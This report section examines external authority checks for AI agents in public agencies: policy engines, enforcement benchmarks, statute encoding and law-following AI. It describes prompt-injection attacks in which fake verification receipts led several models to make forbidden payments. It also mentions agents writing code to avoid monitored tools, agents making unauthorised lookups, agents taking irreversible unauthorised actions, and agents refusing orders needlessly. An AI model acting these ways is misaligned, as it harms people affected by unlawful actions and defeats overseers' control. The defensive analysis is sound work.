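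### Keeping the model away from the check

The check is of little use if the model can influence it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which deals with agents that negotiate access to shared data, argues that rules limit an agent only if the agent cannot write them. The agency should therefore keep its authority records in a store that the model can't change.

The agent should not supply the facts either. If it could tick a box marked "fortnightly evidence received", it would do so when it wrongly believed the evidence had arrived. Bhadane and colleagues describe an agent that reads a property insurance file with three separate problems and reports "one material issue". Their system keeps the three original findings and stores the agent's summary as a claim about them, so software can compare the two.

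Experiments on payments show how easily a false fact can mislead a model. Uchibeke (2026), in *APort Vault*, collected 4,371 attacks from a public competition to trick an AI agent at a simulated bank, and replayed them against 14 models. In 103 of the attacks, people had typed a fake receipt into the chat to make it look as if the bank's verification tool had already approved the recipient. When given the full conversations, seven of the 14 models made a total of 111 payments that the rules did not permit. With a separate check, none of these attacks succeeded, because the check compared the actual recipient with the approved list and did not use the chat.

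The agent must also be unable to act without going through the check. In Bhadane and colleagues' design, a separate connector, rather than the agent, holds the passwords and keys for the systems that matter, and it must get permission from the check before each use. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) warns that an agent able to write code could write its own function for sending emails and so avoid the one that the organisation monitors. An older program or a staff member with direct access to the database can also bypass the check, and Bhadane and colleagues say their design cannot stop actions that don't pass through it.

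### What happens after a refusal

In *The Pre-Action Legitimacy Gap in AI Systems*, Lavi (2026) treats inaction as a proper result that a system should record, and divides it into deferring, escalating and asking for information. Bhadane and colleagues add an outright denial for actions that no one may take. The distinction matters in government because referring a proposal to an officer can fix the problem when it lacks her decision, but when no statute permits the action, a referral only invites somebody senior to approve something she has no power to approve.

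Refusing by default is safe for debts, because Nadia loses nothing while the agency waits for her payslips. It is less safe for payments. If a man's first benefit payment fails the check because a document is missing, he may not be able to pay his rent, and the agency may have a legal duty to decide his claim. The record for a payment should therefore set a deadline for an official to pick up the case, and the agency needs enough officials to meet that deadline.

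Sending everything to officials can overload them. Kaptein and colleagues point out that a large group of agents can generate more requests than people can meaningfully review, and that a reviewer facing a lot of text under time pressure may just approve it. The order of the tests helps a little. The check looks for evidence and procedure before it looks for the officer's decision, so she sees only files that are ready for her, and Nadia's file never reaches her in its original form.

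### Logging the power and suspending it

For each action, the log should identify the provision, the version of the record, the evidence and the officer. Blycha and colleagues include the officer and the version in their log. Such a log might have shown sooner who ended the US humanities grants, but only if the chairman had to log in and record each decision himself, because the DOGE staff who typed his signature could also have typed his name into the log. These logs also collect sensitive information, so the agency has to restrict who can read them.

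The letter to the person affected should give the same legal basis as the log. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, built a program that checks such letters. They used a language model to encode the rules of CalFresh, California's food assistance program, and took 50 cases from published appeal decisions. They reconstructed the county's explanation and the facts of each case, and a logic program tested whether the explanation could be consistent with the rules. If it could not, the program identified the conflicting provisions. They found breaches of the rules in explanations that looked reasonable to human readers. A failed test meant the explanation did not justify the decision, though the decision might still have been right.

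A permission can also go out of date before the system uses it. Bhadane and colleagues describe an agent that may approve insurance claims below $5,000 without senior review. It approves one for $4,800, but before the money goes out, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200. Their system ties each approval to the facts and the version of the rules behind it, cancels the permission if either changes, and checks again just before payment. In a scripted test of 42 cases, it caught 15 approvals that had become invalid, stopped 14 in time, and took steps to make up for the one that had already taken effect. The comparison system never rechecked an approval, so it was bound to miss all 15, and the test shows only that the mechanism works as designed.

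*Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar mechanism that uses version numbers. Withdrawing an approval can raise the number, and any permission with the old number then fails when the agent tries to use it.

An agency can treat an amendment the same way, the safeguard the job-seeker system lacked. When Parliament changes a provision quoted in a record, that version of the record lapses, and every proposal under it fails until a lawyer signs a new version.

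The check needs to cover more than the quoted provision, because Parliament can change a power by amending a definition elsewhere in the Act, and a court can change how the power is interpreted without any amendment. Blycha and colleagues' design therefore covers court decisions as well as legislation. The record should list the definitions and judgments it depends on, and someone has to keep that list up to date. Most amendments will be irrelevant, and a lawyer who has cleared 30 irrelevant ones may not read the next one carefully.

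### Why a high score cannot replace a missing power

Lavi tries to prove that an overall score can't work for a condition that must always hold, such as legal authority. Many systems decide by such a score, and a designer might prefer to include authority in it alongside confidence, data quality and fairness.

In Lavi's model, a scoring system gives each feature of a proposed action a value x between 0 and 1 and a weight w. It adds up the results and allows the action if the total S reaches a threshold θ:

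S = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ, and the system allows the action if S ≥ θ.

The alternative is a non-compensatory rule, which allows an action only if every required condition holds. The following proof shows that the two differ.

1. Take an action that fails one required condition, so that its value for that condition is 0.
2. Make the other features good enough that their weighted values reach θ without it.
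3. The scoring system allows the action, but the rule refuses it, so the two are not equivalent.

Suppose the weights add up to 1, authority has a weight of 0.2, and the threshold is 0.75. An action that has no authority but is perfect in every other respect scores 0.8 and goes ahead. If the model's confidence of 0.97 had the remaining weight of 0.8, Nadia's debt would score 0.776 and also go ahead.

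Lavi then concludes that no choice of weights can guarantee the condition unless the designer turns the score into an explicit system of hard constraints. This conclusion is too strong, because step 2 of the proof assumes that the other features can reach the threshold by themselves, and sometimes they can't. If the weights add up to 1 and authority has weight w, the best possible score without authority is 1 − w, which is below the threshold θ whenever w is greater than 1 − θ.

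| Weight on authority | Best score without authority | Result at a threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.80 | Allowed |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | Allowed |
| 0.30 | 0.70 | Blocked |

So a weight above 0.25 does block every action without authority. One could defend Lavi by saying that a designer who chooses such a weight has turned the score into a hard constraint. That is a fair description as far as authority is concerned, but it makes the claim true almost by definition, and the designer has only had to change a number.

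Weights are a poor way to enforce a required condition such as legal authority. They work only if authority is scored as exactly 0 or 1. If a model estimates authority on a scale, an action with an authority score of 0.2, a weight of 0.3 and full marks on everything else scores 0.7 + 0.06 = 0.76, which passes a threshold of 0.75. Weights also limit the number of required conditions. Each one needs a weight above 1 − θ, where θ is the passing threshold, and the weights cannot add up to more than 1. A threshold of 0.75 therefore allows at most three required conditions, and five would need a threshold above 0.8. If someone later lowers the threshold to clear a backlog, actions that fail a required condition may pass, even though nobody decided to make that condition optional.

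It is simpler to require that every legal condition hold and to apply the confidence score afterwards. For instance, an agency could decide that officers will review only lawful proposals with a confidence above 0.9. This uses accuracy to save officers' time, but not as a substitute for legal authority.

Programmers can build the every-condition rule so that later changes do not weaken it. *Tether* (2026), a system for monitoring agents, includes a computer-checked proof, written in the language Lean, that adding a more permissive rule can never override a refusal. If one record blocks a debt for lack of evidence, a new rule to speed up small debts would not let that debt through.

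### What existing tools test

Organisations already use access-control software, such as Open Policy Agent, Amazon's Cedar and Google's Zanzibar, to control what programs and staff can do. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026), these systems base their decisions on a user's identity, the groups they belong to and the attributes of the thing they want to use. A system like this would stop the mail room clerk from cancelling a parking permit.

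An access check would have let Robodebt through, because the department's program had permission to open the files and record a debt. Lavi reduces this kind of authorization to who may act, while a statute also sets conditions about facts and procedure. Access checks leave those conditions out mainly out of habit. A programmer could probably add "income evidence for each fortnight" to many access policies as an attribute, but somebody would have to know that the Act requires it.

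Newer tools check each action an agent proposes. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a specification called the Open Agent Passport. The passport is a signed file that lists what an agent may do and within what limits, such as payments of up to $5,000 each. Before each action, software outside the model compares the request with the passport and a set of rules. It refuses the request if the passport is inactive, the action isn't listed, no rules exist for the action, or the request breaks a rule. It then signs a record of the result. The check took a median of 53 milliseconds.

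In the competition, attackers got their payment in 74.6 per cent of attempts under loose rules and in none of 879 attempts under the strictest, but the strictest rules allowed no payments to anyone. The later replay is better evidence because it included three sets of rules that allowed payments to some recipients and not others. Without the check, the models made a forbidden payment in 140 of 76,842 runs. With it, they made no forbidden payments in 69,297 runs and still made permitted payments in 25,370. The check caused no measurable delay.

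The 140 failures came from only 24 of the 790 attack sessions, so there is less independent evidence than the number of runs suggests. Uchibeke estimates that the true failure rate with the check could be as high as 0.38 per cent of sessions. Every request in the replay came from an attack, so the replay could not measure how often the check would block an honest customer. Uchibeke founded the company that develops the software. The specification allows for referring a case to a person, but the March version of the software did not yet do this.

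The bigger limitation for a public body is that, as Uchibeke notes, checking payments against a list of approved recipients shows where the money went but not whether the person asking was entitled to it. An agency could list every benefit recipient in the country as approved and still pay them all the wrong amount.

The passport also checks each action separately, so it fits legal procedure poorly. Whether an officer may send Colin a debt notice depends on whether somebody sent him the figures three weeks earlier. Kaptein and colleagues handle such conditions with rules about the whole sequence of an agent's actions. Each rule takes in the agent, what it has done so far, what it proposes to do next and what other agents have done, and gives a probability that the next step would break the rule. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent and the type of action. One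 of their example rules blocks a high-risk agent from any external action until the sequence includes a person's approval.

Kaptein and colleagues combine the rules into a single probability that a step breaks at least one of them. If the probabilities for two rules are 0.1 and 0.2, the combined probability is 1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28. If the probability for an authority rule is 1, the combined probability is also 1, however low the others are. But they also let an organisation set a limit on how many violations it will tolerate in exchange for getting more work done. That may be sensible for minor breaches of company policy. A government agency can't tolerate any steps taken without legal power, so it would have to set the system to block every step with a combined probability of 1. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments.

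Palumbo and colleagues did test rules about earlier steps, using a program called FORGE. People write the rules in Datalog, a language for logical conditions, and a rule against unsupported debts could be a single line:

```
Deny(a) :- RaiseDebt(a), not FortnightlyEvidence(a).
```

This means the program denies action a if it would raise a debt and no fortnightly evidence exists. The closest test to a government service used simulated airline and shop customers, with rules such as who may cancel a booking. The agents had these rules in their instructions with or without FORGE. Adding FORGE raised the share of tasks they completed properly from 74.7 to 81.5 per cent for the airline and from 86.3 to 87.4 per cent for the shop. It added less than 7 per cent to the running time and less than 4 per cent to the cost. Most of the gain came from tasks in which FORGE blocked at least one action, which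 suggests that an agent often finds a permitted way to finish after a refusal.

The drawbacks were greater on a test of resistance to hidden malicious instructions. FORGE cut successful attacks from 14.1 to 0.9 per cent, but the agents completed only 62.5 per cent of ordinary tasks, down from 83.7. At a benefits agency, a drop that large in completed tasks would mean people waiting longer for money.

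In another of their experiments, a group of agents answered questions about the side effects of drugs and needed a supervisor's approval before looking up official drug labels. The agents got all 15 answers right both with and without FORGE. Without it, they broke the approval rule in all 15 runs, making 40 unauthorised lookups in total. With it, they made none, and the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. Testing only the answers would have shown no difference between the two versions.

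FORGE enforces the rules people give it, and Palumbo and colleagues stress that it cannot add a condition the rules leave out. If the record for debts did not mention fortnightly income, FORGE would let Nadia's debt through.

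## Limits of authority that need judgement to apply

An authority check enforces only the conditions that someone has written as tests. The main objection to separating authority from judgement is that many of the most important conditions aren't written that way. Statutes require officials to license only suitable people, or to ask whether someone has made "reasonable efforts", and a program can't determine either by looking up a field in a file. If working out whether a power exists takes good judgement, then authority partly depends on judgement. A check that doesn't assess the quality of a system's judgement will miss those limits.

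### A taxi driver's licence

A hypothetical Act lets a council license taxi drivers. The applicant must be at least 21, and the council must hold a police certificate less than three months old. The council must also be satisfied that the applicant is a "fit and proper person". As with any statutory power, it must act for the Act's purpose, consider relevant factors and act reasonably. Marta, who is 34, applies. Her certificate is two weeks old and shows a shoplifting conviction from nine years ago.

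| Kind of limit | Marta's case | What software can check |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fact, such as age, date or residence | She must be at least 21. | Her date of birth |
| Evidence requirement | The council must hold a recent police certificate. | Whether the file contains one, and its date |
| Evaluative condition, such as "reasonable efforts" or "fit and proper" | The council must be satisfied that she is fit and proper. | Whether an official has recorded a finding |
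| Limit on reasoning, such as proper purpose, relevant matters or reasonableness | The council must not refuse her in order to protect other drivers' incomes. | Which documents the official opened, and which facts the system hid from her |

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note* divides criteria more simply into those that are objective and those that call for judgement. Its examples of the second kind include whether someone has appropriate qualifications and whether an action is in the public interest. Some plain facts need judgement too. Residence is easy to check for most people, but not for a man who spends half of each year at his daughter's house abroad.

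The council can judge Marta's character poorly without exceeding its power, but only up to a point. One official might think that an old shoplifting conviction makes her likely to overcharge tourists, and another might think it irrelevant by now. A court would probably leave that choice to the council, even if the judge preferred the second view. But an official who takes "fit and proper" to mean "never convicted of anything" has asked the wrong question, so her decision to refuse Marta exceeds the council's power and is invalid. The same is true if no reasonable official could have reached her conclusion.

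Limits on reasoning are even harder to test. Two councils could refuse Marta on the same evidence and in identical letters, one because of the conviction and the other because local taxi firms have complained about competition. Checking the action, the evidence and the wording can't show which refusal is lawful, so someone has to find out why each council refused.

If a language model recommended the refusal, its written explanation may not describe what produced the recommendation. Caputo notes that American law requires agencies to give their true reasons, not plausible justifications they thought of later, and suggests the same rule for AI systems. Caputo hopes that tools for examining a model's internal workings could eventually give more assurance than anyone can get about a human official. Such tools would help with this limit only if they were reliable enough to show that the taxi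 firms' complaint had made no difference.

### Three lawyers and the Copyright Act

In late 2020, three legally trained research assistants in Australia spent two weeks turning parts of the Copyright Act into code. Each first defined terms, such as "the work is for research", and then combined them into if-then rules. In the first week they worked alone, for up to 7.5 hours each, on the exceptions that let people copy material for purposes such as study, parody and news reporting. In the second week they met for two hours to agree on the main terms, then encoded other sections.

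The experimenters measured how many terms and rules each pair of coders had in common, as a share of the average number the pair wrote. They then tidied the code, for example by putting every term in the present tense, and measured again.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shared terms | 4.3% | 57.6% |
| Shared rules | 0% | 1.0% |
| Shared terms after tidying | 39.6% | 84.9% |
| Shared rules after tidying | 16.9% | 38.7% |

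These figures exaggerate the legal disagreement, because they compare the text of the programs rather than the answers they produce. One coder can write "A or B leads to C" as a single rule and another as two, and both programs will decide every case the same way. The study also had only three coders, and the sections changed between weeks, so the meeting may not explain the whole improvement.

Some of the differences did concern the law, though. One coder treated "research or study" as a single idea, although an Australian court had considered the two separately. The section on research or study also lists matters to which regard "shall be had", and one of the three coders treated them as ordinary statements instead of obligations. If someone made that mistake with a statute that gives an official a power, the program would omit a limit on the official's reasoning and accept a decision that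 ignored a mandatory consideration. The coders marked vague phrases such as "sufficient acknowledgment" for a person to interpret.

### Checking the code against what happened

*Grading Executable Legal Rules Against Independent Records* (Bae, 2026) cites the copyright experiment and tests encoded law by checking the answers it produces. Korean law gives small and medium-sized companies tax, finance and procurement benefits. Answering the seemingly factual question of whether a company counted as one in March 2017 requires at least five provisions, spread over a statute, a decree, and the decree's annexes and addenda. One addendum let companies that had qualified under the old rules keep their status until 31 March 2018.

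Bae wrote the rules as code and compared the results with what listed companies had stated in their annual reports across 10,901 company-years. The results matched the companies' statements 83 to 86 per cent of the time without the addendum and 89 to 90 per cent with it. Judged by those statements, a lawyer who encoded only the main text of the statute would therefore have got several hundred of these plain facts wrong.

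The addendum could also be read in two ways, depending on whether a company that had outgrown the limits got three more years of grace after March 2018. The choice of reading changed the answer in 189 company-years. The annual reports were consistent with Bae's reading in 130 of these and with the other reading in 59, which is decent support for Bae's.

People usually grade such programs against answers written by someone who has read the same law. Bae warns that a program can then score well by repeating the grader's reading, even if that reading is wrong. An authority record has the same weakness if the lawyer who writes it also writes the test cases. Comparing the program with real decisions avoids this problem, but those decisions may be unlawful. If a tester had graded Robodebt's averaging against the department's own past debts, it would have scored close to 100 per cent.

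Bae's German example has an evaluative condition. Hospitals must perform a minimum number of certain treatments, but a site below the threshold can still be entitled to continue, depending on whether there are "justified substantial doubts" about it. Bae could encode the threshold but not the judgement about doubts. Over four years of insurers' decisions, the share of below-threshold sites that kept their entitlement rose from 34 to 64 per cent, so by the end a program that applied only the threshold would have been wrong about most of them.

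### Language models as coders

Encoding a statute by hand is slow, so agencies would like language models to do it. *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025), from Georgetown University's Beeck Center, documents four experiments with commercial models on the eligibility rules for Medicaid and SNAP, the main US food assistance program. The researchers asked chatbots about specific policies and had models summarise rules in a form that software can read. They also tried to improve the output by training the models further or by letting them look up the policy documents. The Center said its field was still in the early stages of understanding how to use models for this work.

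*Executable Governance for AI* (2025) reports more encouraging results. Its system turns policy documents into rules, which closely matched rules written by people. But ambiguous wording could still lead to incomplete or wrong rules, and the system's compact rule language might not capture conditions about time. Time also caused trouble in the Korean case, and the human coders disagreed over ambiguous wording.

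Bae also had four models write the Korean rules, giving them different selections of the law to work from. No selection method was best for all four models. In an exploratory analysis, giving the models the right provisions helped less when Bae measured the results against the companies' reports than against Bae's own reading. Bae's setup of the comparison explains part of that gap, but the gap is still a reason to distrust high scores from a test that the system's own lawyers wrote.

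### Agents that follow the law by themselves

Statutes may not need to be translated into code before an AI system can follow them. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) points out that earlier scholars imagined programmers hard-coding a few legal rules because computers could not understand ordinary legal language. Current models can read statutes, search for relevant cases and keep track of amendments. The paper therefore proposes that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without giving them rights. Developers would have to design agents for high-stakes settings to refuse illegal orders.

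O'Keefe and colleagues' case for designing AI agents to obey the law is strongest in government. Human officials obey the law partly because they fear prosecution and lawsuits, and some will refuse an unlawful order on principle. An AI agent that is merely loyal to its boss has neither reason to refuse. O'Keefe and colleagues imagine a prison warden who forges a doctor's note to stop a prisoner's medicine, permanently damaging the prisoner's eyesight. The prisoner can sue a human warden. If an AI agent running the prison did the same, he might have nobody to sue, so it matters much more that the agent refuses.

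This is a good argument for agents that won't forge medical notes, but it less clearly covers limits such as "fit and proper", because O'Keefe and colleagues care most about core criminal and constitutional law and are unsure how far the duty should extend. They also leave open how an agent should decide what the law requires. An agent that relies on its own reading may reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. It could instead predict what a court would decide, but that would be hard for the many limits on government that never come before a court. Few people in Marta's position would sue over a taxi licence, so the agent would have few judgments to learn from.

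### How consistently models read legal language

Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025), in *Prompting from the bench*, gave 15 models 138 insurance disputes, such as whether a navigation device is a car "accessory". They asked each question in nine ways, for instance by changing "yes or no" to "no or yes", or by asking whether the person was *not* covered. Small changes like these could reverse a model's answer. The models' answers correlated at best moderately with those of 1,338 Americans who had judged the same disputes. The researchers worry that a party to a case could pick the wording that favours it. An agent that checks its own authority also chooses how to word the question, and that choice could affect the answer it gets.

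Those models, the best known of which was GPT-4, are now old, and later models know much more law. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* that OpenAI's o3 earned several A+ grades on law school exams, where GPT-3.5 had earned at most a B. They also describe a study of negligence in which models, like human jurors, gave more weight to how common a precaution was than to its cost and benefit. This suggests a model might judge "reasonable efforts" roughly as ordinary people do, although other comparisons found differences that depended on the model.

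A model that knows more law can still wrongly treat a legal term as having one correct meaning. The US judge Kevin Newsom asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in a case about whether a contractor's insurance covered an in-ground trampoline. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) observes that asking this way assumes there is one correct answer. Parliament may have left a phrase like "fit and proper" open so that officials could weigh each case. A model that supplied a neat definition for every file would fetter that discretion, even if the definition were sensible.

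Models also tend to rely on newer law even when they have the older provision that applies, which *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) calls recency bias. Bae cites a test on 51,956 Chinese civil judgments that found the same strong bias in nine models. An agent with this bias would be poorly suited to assessing old Australian benefit debts, because the rules on counting income changed in December 2020.

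For authority, the most important test of a model is whether it reports that no law supports an action when that is the case. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) ran a similar test with case law. Each of its 5,314 questions quoted an American court opinion and asked what a case cited there had decided. In 1,670 of them, Demir replaced the right answer with a similar one from another case and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models chose a wrong answer in 38 to 86 per cent of those questions. Demir used inexpensive models with little time to reason, and the worst result came from an old one, so the strongest current models may do better. Even so, a benefits agent that behaved this way would often cite the nearest provision when no provision gave it the power to act.

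Agents can also exceed their instructions. Blycha and colleagues cite published incidents in which agents did so and took irreversible, unauthorised actions.

Caputo draws an analogy to *Loper Bright*, in which, as Caputo understands it, the US Supreme Court ended deference to agencies' readings of their own statutes because deference gave agencies too much autonomy and too little oversight. An agent with the final say on its own permissions would have even more autonomy. The analogy has a limit, because every official has to form some view of her powers before she acts, and nobody thinks that improper unless her view is final.

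An agency can therefore treat an agent's two possible conclusions differently. If the agent concludes that it has no power to refuse Marta's licence, the system should stop and call an official. If it concludes that it does have the power, the other checks should still apply before the refusal goes ahead. This achieves much of what O'Keefe and colleagues want, because the agent can still refuse an illegal order, but it can't authorise an action by its own reasoning alone. The drawback is that the agent will sometimes refuse orders needlessly.

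### What each reply costs

The simplest reply to the objection is to check only plain facts and evidence. This takes little work for each application and would reliably stop the council from licensing a 19-year-old. It doesn't protect against an official who misunderstands "fit and proper", and staff may start to treat a pass as proof that the whole decision is lawful. The tests also need constant updating. Huggins reports that Parliament amended the Social Security Act about once a month on average from 2013 to 2017. She adds that Australian courts rule only on actual disputes, so an agency can't ask a judge in advance whether it has encoded a provision correctly.

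The council could send everything else to an official. If it receives 2,000 applications a year and each takes 15 minutes, the work takes 500 hours, or about a third of one person's working year. A national agency with two million such decisions would need 500,000 hours, or roughly 300 people. The workshop *Proceedings* warn that an agent that consulted a lawyer on every legal question would be far less efficient. The money spent on officials is wasted if they defer to the machine's suggestions.

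A second model could reduce the load by flagging the files that need attention. Demir also tested "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. Wrong citations from the best text-generating model halved when its answers were accepted only if a decision model agreed. On one question, all six text-generating models chose the same wrong answer, while three of the four decision models correctly chose "none of these". It therefore probably helps if the second model is a different kind from the first.

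But caution makes more work for officials. The most cautious decision model still chose a wrong answer in 30 per cent of the questions that had no right one, and it wrongly chose "none of these" in 26 per cent of the others. If those rates carried over to 1,000 proposed actions, of which 100 lacked authority, the adviser would stop 70 of the 100 and about 236 of the 900 lawful ones. Officials would have to read about 306 files to find the 70 without authority. That is less work than reading all 1,000, but 30 people would still be subject to unlawful decisions. The real rates could be much better or worse, since choosing between summaries of American cases is only loosely similar to applying a licensing Act.

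Parliament could instead redraft the Act so that software can apply it. Blycha and colleagues argue that written law must take a form that AI agents can comply with. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) considers writing law as code from the start. This would be rigorous, but few people are fluent in both law and formal logic. The paper favours having models translate ordinary legal text, formal systems verify the result and people adjudicate.

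Parliament might replace the "fit and proper" test for taxi drivers with "no conviction for violence or dishonesty in the past five years". Marta would get her licence in seconds, and the council could no longer turn her down to please the local taxi firms. But a man whom three passengers had reported for threatening them would also get a licence if no court had convicted him. A woman who was convicted of stealing food four years ago, when she was homeless, would be refused however well she had done since, and as in aged care, nobody would have the power to make an exception.

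A narrower amendment would avoid most of this. The Act could require the council to license anyone over 21 with a clean certificate and no complaints on file, and require an official to decide all other applications. Software could then lawfully approve most applicants, if the Act also allowed software to make that decision. Marta would have to wait for an official to read her file, and the official could still make the wrong decision.
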